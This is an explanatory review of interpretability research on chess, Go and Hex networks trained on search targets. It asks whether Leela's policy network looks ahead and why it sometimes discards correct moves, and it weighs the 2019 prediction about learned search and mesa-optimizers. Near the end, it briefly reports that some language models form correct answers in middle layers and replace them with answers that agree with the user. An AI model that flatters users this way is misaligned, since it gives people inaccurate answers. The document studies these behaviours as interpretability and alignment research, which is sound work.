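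After more training, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned to imitate. The network used a single forward pass for each move, while the search used 10,000 simulations.

The network can still learn from search at that point, because what it learns from one search improves the next, which becomes its new target. When Anthony and colleagues used the network to guide the search, the new search beat the old one in 97 per cent of games. Doubling the old search's simulations gave it a score of only 56 per cent. They describe the gap between the network and the improved search as an upper limit on how much the network can gain in a round. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that search continued to improve greatly on MuZero's raw policy throughout training, so the network could still gain by predicting the search more accurately.

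### Does the search find ideas before the network encodes them?

If the network learns mainly by imitating the search, the search should be able to use an idea before the network represents it. Alternatively, the network might first learn an idea from the results of games, through the value head, and the search might use it only afterwards.

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) examined this using an AlphaZero-style program for 9-by-9 Hex that ran 64 simulations per move. They chose nine concepts that people teach to Hex players, each a pattern of pieces and empty cells. The simplest is the bridge, which is two pieces of the same colour with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of the cells, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other.

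They tested for the concepts at 21 saved stages of training, using two kinds of test. In the behavioural tests, they built positions that the program could win only by using the concept correctly. For instance, the opponent would play into a bridge and the program had to reply in the other cell. They gave these tests both to the full search and to the policy network alone. In the probing tests, they trained a simple linear classifier to tell from the network's internal activations whether a pattern was on the board. To check that the classifier was detecting something meaningful in Hex, they compared it with one trained on boards with scrambled cells.

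The search began passing the behavioural tests before the policy network did, and the behavioural results generally began to improve before the probe results did. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search seems to discover the concepts first and the network then learns them as it is trained to match the search. They note that this "need not have been the case".

The order is what one would expect if the visit-count target drives learning, but it is not proof. The search uses the network, so it could pass a test early by amplifying a slight preference the network already had. The correct moves began to stand out from the alternatives before the program could reliably pass the tests, which suggests this may have happened. Lovering and colleagues also did not alter the network's representations to see whether its play changed, and they say their results do not establish a causal link.

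At the end of training, the program still played useless moves in about a quarter of the tests involving cells that could no longer affect the result. Neither the search nor the loss rewards winning quickly. When every move wins, the visit counts are a poor guide to which move is best, so the network can learn little from them.

### Could pattern recognition be enough?

The policy loss depends only on the probabilities that the network outputs, not on how it computes them. A network that predicted the search's results purely by recognizing patterns would have the same loss as one that made the same predictions by looking ahead. So training favors look-ahead only to the extent that it helps the network predict the search's results, and it may not help much.

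The Hex results give this objection some support. All nine concepts in the study were patterns that make look-ahead unnecessary. With a bridge, for example, the search may have to try both of the opponent's moves and find the reply to each, but a network that recognizes the pattern can go straight to the answer. Anthony and colleagues' network must also have relied heavily on shortcuts, because it had only about 14 layers and cannot have matched a search of 10,000 simulations by repeating it. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that MuZero's raw policy in Atari games seems to have "learned to internalise the benefits of search", which a network could do without carrying out a search itself.

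Patterns work less well when positions that look alike have different answers. In the puzzle, the sacrifice works because the capture is forced and the rook can then reach h4. If a black piece on the other side of the board guarded h4, most of the features that suggest a knight sacrifice would still be present, but the search would find no mate and the training target would be different. The network could learn a separate exception for every such detail, but AlphaZero's chess training drew fewer than three billion positions, counting repeats, so almost every middlegame position in a new game is new to the network. A general way of checking where the rook can go after the capture would handle many of these cases at once.

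This advantage is limited by how much a network can compute in one pass. In Go, a ladder is a chain of forced captures that can run across the whole board, and a single distant stone can decide whether it works. Beginners learn ladders early, but in the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues report with surprise that their program understood them only much later in training. They do not explain why, but a ladder may be too long for the network to follow in one pass and too sensitive to distant stones to recognize as a local pattern.

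If so, training on visit counts should encourage the network to look ahead mainly in positions where the important line is short and forced and a small change to the board would change the best move. In quiet positions, search mostly favors the moves that good pattern-matching would already pick, so the network would gain little from looking ahead.

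## What Leela's policy network represents about future moves

Jenner and colleagues tested Leela for look-ahead by altering the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. They gave it positions where the best move works only because of a later one, and interfered with the activations most likely to represent that later move. Then they measured how much less likely the network was to play the best move. They kept external search off throughout.

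An earlier Leela model had played games using tree search, and the new network learned to predict the stored results of those searches. The new network did not use search during its own training, but it had the same kind of policy target as AlphaZero's.

### A list of numbers for each square

Leela's transformer keeps a separate list of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares and updates every list in each of its 15 layers. Attention heads move information between squares. For a given position, each head computes a 64-by-64 table of attention weights, which set how much information moves from one square to another. Each layer has 24 heads, for a total of 360, so a forward pass uses about 1.5 million attention weights.

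The policy head scores a move from the final activations at just two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also represent future moves at the squares they involve. In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice, the knight goes to g6 on the first move, and the rook gives checkmate on h4 on the third. If the network looks ahead, the activations at h4 should contain information about the rook move, and changing them should make the network less likely to play the knight to g6.

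Leela normally takes in recent positions as well as the current one. Inventing a believable history for every altered position would have been difficult, so the researchers retrained the network slightly to use only the current position, and it played just as well.

### Choosing the puzzles

The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, a free chess website. Each puzzle has a single winning move and comes with its principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. They used only puzzles whose principal variation was at least three moves long.

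Simple heuristics can solve many of these puzzles, so the researchers used a much smaller Leela network, with 390,000 weights, to filter out the easy ones. They kept a puzzle only if the small network gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at most 10 per cent and the full network gave each at least 50 per cent. They also required the small network to give the opponent's reply at least 50 per cent, so that the line was close to forced. This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5 per cent of the original set.

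The researchers kept only puzzles that the network solved, so they knew which line of moves to look for. When the network fails a puzzle, it may be following any of many wrong lines, or it may have found the right move and then discarded it.

### Activation patching

Their main technique, activation patching, tests what a group of activations contributes to the output. It uses the puzzle position and a "corrupted" copy with one small change. The researchers run the network on the corrupted position and save its activations. Then they run it on the original puzzle, overwrite the activations at one square in one layer with the saved ones, and let the forward pass continue. If the correct move becomes less likely, the overwritten activations contained information that the network needed and that differed between the two positions.

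The choice of corruption determines what this can reveal. Removing the knight would make the knight move impossible, and almost any network would react. Jenner and colleagues wanted changes that ruin the best move for reasons that simple heuristics miss. For each puzzle, a program generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving some other piece to an empty square. It kept a candidate only if it met three conditions:

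- The full network's probability for the original best move fell below 10 per cent.
- The small network hardly reacted to the change, with its log odds for that move falling by no more than 0.2.
- The position did not become much better for the player, since the original move might then look worse only because a stronger one had appeared.

The program picked the remaining candidate that least changed the small network's probabilities across all moves. In the knight puzzle, the altered square was h6, on the same file as h4.

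The log odds of a move with probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so a probability of 50 per cent has log odds of 0. Measuring changes in log odds makes it easier to compare puzzles in which the network initially assigns different probabilities to the move.

In the early layers, patching the altered square had the largest effect because that square is the only difference between the two inputs. In the last layers, patching the 1st move's target square had the largest effect, as expected, since the policy head computes the move's score partly from that square. In the middle layers, the 3rd move's target square became important. Patching it in layer 10 reduced the correct move's log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50 to 13 per cent.

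For comparison, they found which of the other 61 squares in each puzzle did the most damage when patched, and averaged those maximum effects over all the puzzles. In layer 10 the average was 0.55, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to about 37 per cent. So the square where a piece will land two moves later matters much more than even the most important of the other 61.

### Heads that carry information between moves

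If the network uses what it stores at h4 to choose the knight move, the information has to get from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues patched the attention heads one at a time, and head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8 per cent of puzzles, the largest of the 4,096 entries in its attention pattern was the one that carries information from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's. Jenner and colleagues describe this as moving information "backward in time".

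They tested this by ablating that single entry (setting it to zero). In more than 10 per cent of puzzles, this reduced the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Ablating the head's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect. The head's position in layer 12 is also consistent with this, because the 3rd move's target matters most just before layer 12 and the 1st move's target matters most afterwards. But in most puzzles, ablating the single entry had a smaller effect, so L12H12 can't be the only route.

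Other heads seem to help work out what a future move would achieve. In these heads, each square draws information mainly from the squares that a particular piece could reach from it. Jenner and colleagues named them piece-movement heads and found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. A rook head could help the network work out what a rook on h4 would attack, even though no rook is there yet.

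To test this, they blocked information from leaving the 3rd move's target square through the heads for the piece that moves there, except to the square the piece came from. For a rook going from d4 to h4, only d4 could still receive information from h4 through any of the 29 rook heads. This let the network analyze the move itself but not its consequences. They used only puzzles that continue beyond the 3rd move, so that the move had consequences to analyze.

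The log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, made little difference, so the drop is unlikely to be just a general effect of disrupting the network's attention.

The final version of the paper adds results for the value head, which shares the body of the network with the policy head. Jenner and colleagues repeated the interventions and measured the value head's estimate of the chance of winning. The results were similar, so what the network computes about the later move also affects its evaluation of the position.

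### Reading the 3rd move from the activations

These interventions show that information at the 3rd move's target matters, but not that it identifies the 3rd move. To test for that, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe, a small separate model that tries to predict some fact from a network's activations. Theirs gives every square y a score,

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_1),

where h_y is the list of activations at square y and h_1 is the list at the 1st move's target. U and V are learned matrices that reduce each list from 768 numbers to 32, and the dot multiplies the two short lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The square with the highest score is the probe's prediction for where the 3rd move will land. This copies the way an attention head decides which squares to read from, because L12H12 had suggested that the network makes the connection in this form. A second probe of the same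 kind predicts the square the piece will come from.

They trained the probe on 70 per cent of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Using activations from after layer 12, it found the 3rd move's target 92 per cent of the time. On a copy of Leela with random weights, probes trained in the same way managed 15 per cent. (Guessing a square blindly would succeed less than 2 per cent of the time, but even a random network passes along some information about where the pieces are.)

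The random baseline shows that the probe isn't computing the answer by itself from the raw position. But the probe could still be assembling the answer from ordinary features of the present position that only a trained network would supply, such as which squares near the king are undefended. The probe has only about 49,000 weights in U and V, which limits how much it could assemble. A probe can also find information that a network never uses, so the result is convincing mainly in combination with the patching and ablation experiments.

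### Sacrifices and longer lines

In 83 per cent of the puzzles that remained after filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece and the opponent captures it. The share in the original puzzles was 47 per cent. The filter may have kept so many sacrifices because a small network that relies on simple heuristics would tend to reject them.

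Jenner and colleagues therefore analysed the two groups separately. In the 17 per cent of puzzles with different target squares, most effects pointed in the same direction but were much weaker. L12H12 was an exception, because removing the entry that links the 3rd move to the 1st did less damage than removing all the others. The head may have a different function in those puzzles. So the evidence for look-ahead is strongest for sacrifices.

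*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined this dependence on puzzle type in the same network. Cruz labelled each puzzle by its sequence of target squares, numbering the squares in order of first appearance. The knight puzzle is 112, because the first two moves both land on g6 and the third lands on h4. A line with three different targets is 123. Cruz then extended the patching experiments to the player's third and fourth turns, the 5th and 7th moves, and added a set of about 2,200 puzzles with lines of exactly seven moves.

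The importance of a future move depended on how it related to the two moves just before it:

| Targets of three successive moves | Typical case | Effect of patching the last target |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, C | The opponent captures the player's piece and the player moves somewhere else | Strong |
| A, B, C | All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
| A, C, C | The player captures the piece that the opponent has just moved | Weak |

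This ordering held for the 3rd and 5th moves, and roughly for the 7th. Patching the 5th move's target had a noticeable effect in most types of five-move puzzle. The effect was strongest in the pattern 11223, where the player gives up one piece and then another, and almost absent in 11233. The effect of the 7th move was small, and a probe for its target did only slightly better on Leela than on a random network. Cruz concludes that the 7th move is close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

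L12H12 also carries information from the 5th move's target directly to the 1st in some types of puzzle, and to the 3rd in others. The head responds to the A, A, C pattern wherever it occurs in the line, which suggests that the network has learned a reusable operation for such sequences. A few types of puzzle did not fit this rule.

Different heads seem to handle different situations. L12H12 matters most when the line ends in checkmate, and another head in the same layer, L12H17, matters more when it doesn't. In three-move puzzles of types 122 and 123, patching any single head had little effect. Either the network spreads the computation across many heads there, or it relies less on look-ahead.

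*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer Leela network on mating puzzles without external search, and also found that performance falls as lines get longer. The network solved 99.6 per cent of mates in one, 89.0 per cent of mates in three and 70.7 per cent of mates in five. A mate in five is a line of nine moves, longer than any for which Cruz found evidence of look-ahead. But the network may be able to recognize a good first move without seeing the whole line, so solving these puzzles doesn't show that it saw all nine moves at the start.

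### Does the network compare different lines?

All the evidence so far concerns the one correct line, so it is evidence of look-ahead. For learned search, the network would also have to consider an alternative line and choose between the two based on where they lead.

Cruz looked for this in puzzles where the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent. The network also had to assign a high probability to how each line would continue. The first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares, and the correct line could not end in checkmate. Of about four million Lichess puzzles, 609 met these criteria.

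Here, A is the correct line and B is the alternative. When Cruz patched the target square of B's 3rd move, the network often became more likely to play A's 1st move, and patching A's 3rd move often made B's 1st move more likely. The network was therefore using information about the later part of both lines. The attention head L12H12 seemed to carry information from the 3rd move to the 1st within each line, but not between the lines.

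Cruz describes this as the network considering multiple move sequences. But how much comparison does it demonstrate? The move probabilities must add up to one, so anything that lowers the score of one move makes the others more likely. If two moves have nearly all the probability, the log odds of playing A are approximately

z_A − z_B,

where z_A and z_B are the scores of the two first moves. Suppose that patching B's 3rd move lowers z_B by 0.5. The log odds of A then rise by 0.5, even if the network computed the two scores independently and nothing before the final step compared them.

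This could still count as a very small search. If each score depended on how good the position would be at the end of its line, choosing the higher score would mean choosing the better line. The experiment doesn't establish this, and each score might instead reflect whether a particular follow-up is available, regardless of how good the resulting position is. The evidence is also thinner than the total of 609 suggests, because each puzzle type that Cruz plots has only 36 to 111 examples. In half to two thirds of the puzzles, the network already clearly preferred one of the moves.

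Lin and colleagues approached the same question by breaking the newer network's computation into smaller parts. They trained replacements for its layers that produce nearly the same outputs using only a few "features" at a time from a dictionary of thousands. Many features have a recognizable meaning, such as "an enemy knight is here" or "my queen could give checkmate on this square". By removing features one at a time, they found which ones affected the probability of a given move.

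They did this for the network's top two moves in many positions and kept the 100 most influential features for each move. On average, the two sets shared about 13 features, or 7 per cent of all the features in either set. When the network strongly preferred one move, the overlap was below 2 per cent. Features also influenced others in the same set much more than they influenced features in the competing move's set.

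Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning, and it resembles the separate processing that Cruz found. They also point out that it fits the design of the policy head, which scores each move from its starting and destination squares. But a network that used only heuristics could also evaluate moves separately, using different features for each. There is still no evidence that the network evaluates the position at the end of each line, or that it considers several opponent replies to the same move.

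### Where are the opponent's moves?

Patching revealed little sign that the network considers the opponent's reply, which would seem to be an essential step if it were working through a line one move at a time. When the 2nd move had its own target square, changing the activations there had no unusual effect. Cruz found the same for the 4th move.

Jenner and colleagues suggest two explanations. They had selected puzzles in which the reply was easy to guess, so the network might need little computation to find it. Alternatively, hiding the opponent's best reply would not make the player's first move look worse. If patching removes the information that a pawn can capture the knight on g6, for example, the probability of moving the knight there should not fall. An experiment that measures drops in the correct move's probability would then miss the reply even if the network had represented it.

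Cruz's probes support the idea that the network contains information about future moves. In lines with five different targets, they identified both the player's and the opponent's moves with high accuracy, though they were less accurate on the 4th move than on the 5th. But these probes don't show that the network uses this information.

The features found by Lin and colleagues suggest that the network may also represent some replies as defended squares. One of their examples is a mate in two with the same key moves as the knight puzzle, a sacrifice on g6 followed by a rook move to h4. The network represented Black's capture on g6 as the fact that a pawn on h7 defended that square. At h4, a group of features represented the rook's attack, and a feature in one of the last layers then carried information about this attack to the g6 square.

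Lin and colleagues also showed in another position that such facts can affect the choice of move. White could give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, because Black's rook did not defend it. They took the feature that marks squares defended by an enemy rook and copied its activation to h7. The network then behaved as though the pawn were protected, and the probability it gave the winning capture fell from 29 to 9 per cent. This position needs only one move of look-ahead, so the result doesn't show how the network handles replies deeper in a line.

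### Calculation or stored patterns

None of these studies fully explains the algorithm, a limitation that Jenner and colleagues list first for their own work, so a more sceptical interpretation is possible. The activations at h4 might represent something about the present position, such as "a rook could reach this square and attack along the file towards the king". A network that had seen many similar attacks could learn to combine this with other features and favour the knight sacrifice. Cruz concedes that the results cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

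The difference between the two may be smaller than it sounds. A square the rook could go to next is a possible future move. If the network uses that information to decide whether to sacrifice the knight now, it meets the definition of look-ahead, which doesn't specify how the network found the move. It is still uncertain how general the method is. The network could store a separate answer for each attacking pattern, have a procedure that works out the consequences of almost any move, or do something in between.

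The piece-movement heads are evidence against the first extreme, because the network uses them for different pieces and on different squares. L12H12 is also evidence against it, because it responds to the same pattern at different points in a line. But the large differences between types of puzzle are hard to reconcile with a single general procedure. A collection of partly general methods, each suited to certain kinds of tactic, fits the results better than either extreme.

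A network can learn tactical patterns without learning from search. Monroe and colleagues trained a chess network of similar design to predict human players' moves and found features for forks and pins in it. They did not test it for look-ahead.

Lin and colleagues provide more detail about the intermediate steps, but their work has limits of its own. Their substitute layers reproduce the originals imperfectly, and their explanations of individual features depend partly on human interpretation. Their knight-sacrifice case supports the earlier finding in a different Leela network, but it is one position, and they did not repeat the tests on thousands of puzzles.

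Jenner and colleagues also chose puzzles where they expected look-ahead and where the network played well, so we can't infer from their results how often it looks ahead in ordinary games. But they claim only that it looks ahead in some positions, and choosing favourable cases is a reasonable way to test that claim. They set the thresholds for selecting puzzles after inspecting a few by hand, and did not tune them using results from inside the network.

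### Go networks and ladders

Other researchers have examined networks trained on search in Go, mostly using ladders, which are long forced capturing sequences. A single stone in the ladder's path, called a ladder breaker, can let the defender escape. Playing out the sequence would show whether the defender escapes, but a simpler method that looks for a stone along the diagonal might too.

*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) investigated how Leela Zero's network detects ladder breakers. Leela Zero is an open recreation of AlphaGo Zero, and its network learned to predict search results in the same way. Intervening on the network's activations showed that this judgement came mainly from a single channel, one of the 256 grids of numbers that each layer computes. Because the network is convolutional, information spreads outwards across the board from one layer to the next. The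 signal appeared almost as early as information from the distant stone could have arrived.

That timing seems to favour the simpler method. If the network first played out the ladder and then checked whether it worked, the answer would probably take more layers to appear. But later layers could also use this early signal in their calculations, so it doesn't rule out look-ahead elsewhere in the network.

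A commenter on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* who had built Go networks pointed out that Leela Zero sometimes fails to detect that a large group of stones is one move from capture. Counting the empty points next to the group would reveal this, so the commenter suggested that such networks instead learn "a bunch of heuristics on top of heuristics" that nearly always work.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested whether other Go networks contained information about ladders. The researchers froze the trained networks and added a new output to predict whether the threatened stones would escape, so the output could use only information that the networks already computed. They trained and tested it on more than a million ladders from online games, half of which ended in escape. The results agreed with an earlier finding that AlphaZero-like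 Go programs struggle to recognize ladders fully.

These findings do not contradict the ones from Leela. A ladder can be much longer than seven moves, the length of the longest lines in which Cruz found traces of look-ahead, and the chess networks are transformers, in which information can pass between any two squares in a single layer. But the findings show that training on search results doesn't guarantee a general method for following forced sequences. Earlier studies of AlphaZero's chess network don't help answer the question because, as Jenner and colleagues note, they looked for recognizable chess concepts and did not specifically test for look-ahead or search.

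### Which claims about suppression survive

The evidence from Leela rules out the strong claim that built-in search stops a network from learning any look-ahead. Sacrifices provide many counterexamples. Patching, ablation and probing all point to the same squares, and the interventions change the move the network prefers. The 2019 prediction was weaker, so this evidence does not rule it out.

Whether the network learned *less* look-ahead than it would have without search remains open, because none of these studies included a matching network trained without search. The average drop of 1.88 in log odds found in Leela could be larger or smaller than the drop in such a network. Researchers have also found look-ahead in networks that learned to play the puzzle game Sokoban without built-in search, so finding it in Leela doesn't mean that search was the cause.

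The results are also compatible with the third possibility, that built-in search reduced the incentive to learn look-ahead but other pressures outweighed it. One such pressure is the policy loss, which penalizes the network's mistakes even when the search corrects them. In the puzzles, look-ahead is strongest in short, forced lines where a small change to the board changes the best move, roughly as that explanation would predict. But this is weak support, because researchers selected the puzzles for those properties.

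The original prediction was about mesa-optimizers, and the evidence for those is even weaker. Leela's network looks ahead in some positions, probably along more than one line at a time, but nobody has yet shown that it compares the outcomes of those lines using an objective represented inside it.

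## When the network finds the right move and does not play it

Jenner and colleagues tested only puzzles that Leela solved, so they excluded any where it found the right move and then discarded it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) looked for discarded solutions in the same network and found thousands.

In one of their examples, Black can capture a piece on f1 with the queen, which gives check and leads to a forced mate. Every other legal move leaves Black the equivalent of more than four pawns behind. Partway through the forward pass, after layer 12, the network's activations favour the queen capture with a probability of 88 per cent. In the final output it has 6 per cent. (The 15 layers are numbered from 0, so layer 13 is the last but one.)

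### Reading a move from each layer

Sandmann and colleagues obtained the 88 per cent with the logit lens, a technique that other researchers first used on language models. Logits are the raw move scores that the policy head normally computes from the last layer's activations. Each layer only adds to a running record, so the activations after an earlier layer, such as layer 6, are in roughly the format that the policy head takes as input. The logit lens applies the policy head to these earlier activations to get a probability for every move.

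Leela's design complicates this because the network rescales its activations twice in every layer. Sending the activations from layer 6 straight to the policy head would skip all the later rescaling. Sandmann and colleagues instead ran the full forward pass but set the later layers' contributions to zero, keeping only the rescaling. Whether they also kept some constant offsets changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

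They then treated the policy from each layer as a separate chess player and held a tournament. Each pair played 400 games, from 200 different openings.

| Policy read after | Elo in this tournament |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 8 | 1,030 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 11 | 1,117 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Final output | 2,268 |

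Playing strength barely changes through the middle of the network, then rises by more than 1,100 points over the last three layers. The last layer alone adds about 600 points, enough for an expected score of 97 per cent against the policy from the layer before. When the researchers ran the same policies as bots on Lichess, the largest gains again came at the end of the network.

No one trained the policy head on middle-layer activations, so a reading from a middle layer is not a decision that the network made and then reversed. The low ratings also show that these readings are usually worse than the final output, which makes it more surprising that they are sometimes right when the final output is wrong.

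### How the researchers chose the forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the correct first move is the top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. They started from the same Lichess puzzles as Jenner and colleagues and used a similar filter to keep hard puzzles with nearly forced lines.

They also required the full network to give a probability of more than 50 per cent to each of the player's later moves in the line, which means the network can finish the combination if someone else plays the first move. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, which they compared with 23,601 solved ones. Four other Leela networks of various sizes also forgot puzzles.

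The definition of a forgotten puzzle is broad, however. In the example, the queen capture already had 46 per cent after layer 0, long before the attention heads that carry look-ahead information. Early layers often favour captures and checks, and 98 per cent of the forgotten solutions start with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so an early layer can be right by luck. Some puzzles are also near misses. In one, the final output gave a winning queen sacrifice 35.99 per cent and a quiet pawn move 36.12 per cent. Only 44 per cent of forgotten puzzles still had the correct move ranked first at layer 13, and these are the clearest cases of the last layer overriding a solution.

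### Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles and found nearly the same pattern as in solved puzzles, which suggests that the network looks ahead even in puzzles it fails. Patching the square where the 3rd move lands reduced the log odds of the correct first move, and 86 per cent of the forgotten puzzles they could test this way met their criterion for look-ahead. A probe identified the 3rd move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on solved puzzles. Probes on a network with random weights also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so part of the gap may come from the puzzles themselves.

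The network could hold information about a later move without having used it to reach the correct answer at layer 13. To test this, the researchers took 2,068 puzzles in which the network showed look-ahead and ranked the correct move first at that layer. They cut the single entry in head L12H12 that links the 3rd move's target square to the 1st's. The correct move lost its lead in 30 per cent of these puzzles, compared with 10 per cent when they cut the head's other 4,095 entries instead. Cutting the L12H12 entry together with the matching one in L13H3, one of the further heads Cruz had identified, raised the figure to 44 per cent.

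So look-ahead was necessary for the intermediate solution in a substantial minority of these puzzles. The true share may be higher, because the information can travel by other routes. But the evidence better supports Sandmann and colleagues' statement that look-ahead "operates normally" in forgotten puzzles than the stronger idea that the network finds every one of these solutions by looking ahead and then discards it.

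### A late preference for safe moves

In 68 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the network replaces the solution with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a general preference for safety and measured it with the hand-written evaluation formula of Stockfish 8, which has separate terms for things like king safety and threats. For each term c and each layer ℓ, they calculated

Δc_ℓ = Σ_m π_ℓ(m) · [c(s_m) − c(s)],

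where s is the current position, s_m is the position after move m, and π_ℓ(m) is the probability that the logit lens gives the move at that layer. The result is the average change in the term if the layer's policy chose the move. For example, suppose a layer gives 0.6 to a move that improves the player's king safety by 20 hundredths of a pawn, and 0.4 to one that worsens it by 10. Its preference for king safety is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8.

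Across 10,000 positions from ordinary games between chess programs, the early and middle layers on average favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. From about layer 11, the policy increasingly favoured moves that protect its own king and reduce the opponent's threats. Playing strength also rises most in these later layers, so the shift towards safety probably helps in most games.

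The researchers tested whether this preference causes the failures by changing it directly, which is called steering. Using ordinary positions again, they calculated which change in the activations would most affect the network's preference for a given term, then added or subtracted that change at all 64 squares. The most effective intervention reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats at layer 13. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6 to about 92.5 per cent, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. The same intervention, unchanged, recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles outside that set. Random changes of the same kind helped much less.

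This result is harder to interpret because the same intervention also solved 34 per cent of the general-set puzzles that the network had never solved at any layer. In those puzzles, the lens had shown no discarded solution to restore. Steering may simply make the network more aggressive, which helps in puzzles because the answer is nearly always a forcing move.

Sandmann and colleagues checked for this by measuring how strongly each of Stockfish's terms separates captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from other moves. Terms that separated them better tended to recover more forgotten puzzles, with a correlation of 0.45. But three of the four safety terms recovered more puzzles than this relationship predicted, and the fourth, the player's own king safety, recovered only slightly more. A preference for forcing moves therefore explains only part of the effect.

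Steering in layer 2 was almost as effective as steering in layer 13. It hardly changed the correct move's probability in the middle layers, and about three quarters of the improvement appeared in the final layer. This is good evidence that the final layer does much of the overriding, though the researchers have not worked out how. Stockfish's terms are also only stand-ins for whatever the network represents, and they describe the position just one move ahead.

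These causal tests used one network, but Lin and colleagues describe a similar failure in a newer one, in the position with the queen's mating capture on h7. The network preferred a pawn capture on g7 to the mate, by 36 per cent to 29. They traced its indecision to features concerned with defending the g2 pawn. These features seemed to have too much influence and favoured the more conservative move. This is only one position, but the explanation is close to Sandmann and colleagues'.

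### Would training have asked for the right move?

If the self-play search that supplies Leela's policy targets also favored the safe move in these positions, the network would be doing what it was trained to do.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore ran that search on every puzzle, with the settings that had produced the network's training data. On forgotten puzzles, the correct move received 93.1 per cent of the search's visits on average, and it was the most visited move in 99.4 per cent of those puzzles. Training a network on these positions would have pushed it strongly towards playing the solution.

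The last layer halves the average policy loss on solved puzzles, from 1.03 at layer 13 to 0.52, but raises it on forgotten puzzles, from 1.72 to 2.22. Sandmann and colleagues think these positions almost certainly never came up in training. They conclude that the network learned a preference that works in ordinary positions and carried it over to positions where it fails.

The search succeeds because the value head detects the win once the correct move has been played. On average, it gives the player a 22 per cent chance of winning in the puzzle position and a 76 per cent chance after the correct move. The self-play settings also make the search try every legal move from the puzzle position at least once, so it can't ignore a sacrifice just because the policy gives it a low probability. In most of the 49 puzzles where the search still chose another move, the value head had rated the position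 after the correct move as lost.

### What the last layer costs the search

In match play, Leela's search has no such rule and depends more on the policy. Sandmann and colleagues ran the engine with its default settings and limited the number of positions it could examine. They compared the normal network with a version that took its policy from layer 13 but kept the normal value head.

| Positions searched | Forgotten: final layer | Forgotten: layer 13 | Solved: final layer | Solved: layer 13 |
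|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (policy alone) | 0% | 43.7% | 100% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 99.98% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | over 99.99% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | over 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 100% | 99.97% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 100% | 99.99% |

The normal engine finds most of the forgotten solutions with a modest search, but it has to search more positions than it would with the policy from layer 13. This is because the policy guides the search, and the last layer lowers the median probability of the forgotten solutions from 0.26 to 0.16. On solved puzzles, the last layer raises the solution's median probability from 0.47 to 0.80, so the search needs less work to find the answer.

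The opposite effects in the two sets come partly from how the researchers defined the sets, since the final layer fails every puzzle in the forgotten set and solves every puzzle in the solved set. Pooling the two sets gives a fairer comparison. With no search, the final layer solves 73 per cent of the combined puzzles and layer 13 solves 68 per cent. With 8 positions searched, the final layer solves 88 per cent and layer 13 solves 92 per cent. On these puzzles, then, the final layer improves the network's play without search but makes the network a slightly worse guide to the search. Ordinary games could well give a different result.

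### Suppression or a habit from ordinary positions?

At first, these failures seem to reflect a division of labour, in which the network proposes solid moves and the search handles the tactics. The complete program loses little this way, because searching 128 positions recovers 92 per cent of the forgotten solutions. This would be a form of suppression that the 2019 paper did not describe, in which the network still learns to look ahead but makes less use of the results because the search compensates.

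Training offers no obvious way for this to develop. The test of the training target confirms that the policy loss would have penalized these mistakes, even though the search corrects them. The pooled results also don't suggest an efficient division of labour between the network and the search, since the search finds the tactics sooner without the network's last layer.

The value head provides another reason for doubt. It learns to predict the results of games played with search, which nearly always finds these wins. A network that had adapted to search could rely on it to find the sacrifice while its value head still rated the position as winning. Instead, the value head's estimate is 22 per cent, close to the 23 per cent average of its estimates after moves chosen by the raw policy. Both heads miss the win, which looks more like a shared error in unfamiliar positions than reliance on search.

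A habit learned from ordinary positions explains more of the evidence. Giving up a queen is usually a serious mistake, so a network that must answer in one pass will do well on average if it tends to avoid such moves. Sandmann and colleagues also point to language models that use no search but form correct answers in their middle layers and replace them in later ones, for instance with an answer that agrees with the user, so this kind of override evidently doesn't require an external search.

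Search could still have contributed to the habit indirectly, though nobody has tested this. In self-play, both sides search before every move, so they should rarely allow a winning sacrifice. The puzzles come from Lichess games, where players blunder much more often. If winning sacrifices were rare in training, the network had few chances to learn when a sacrifice works. Built-in search would then have weakened the network's tactics by limiting the positions it trained on, rather than by making look-ahead less useful.

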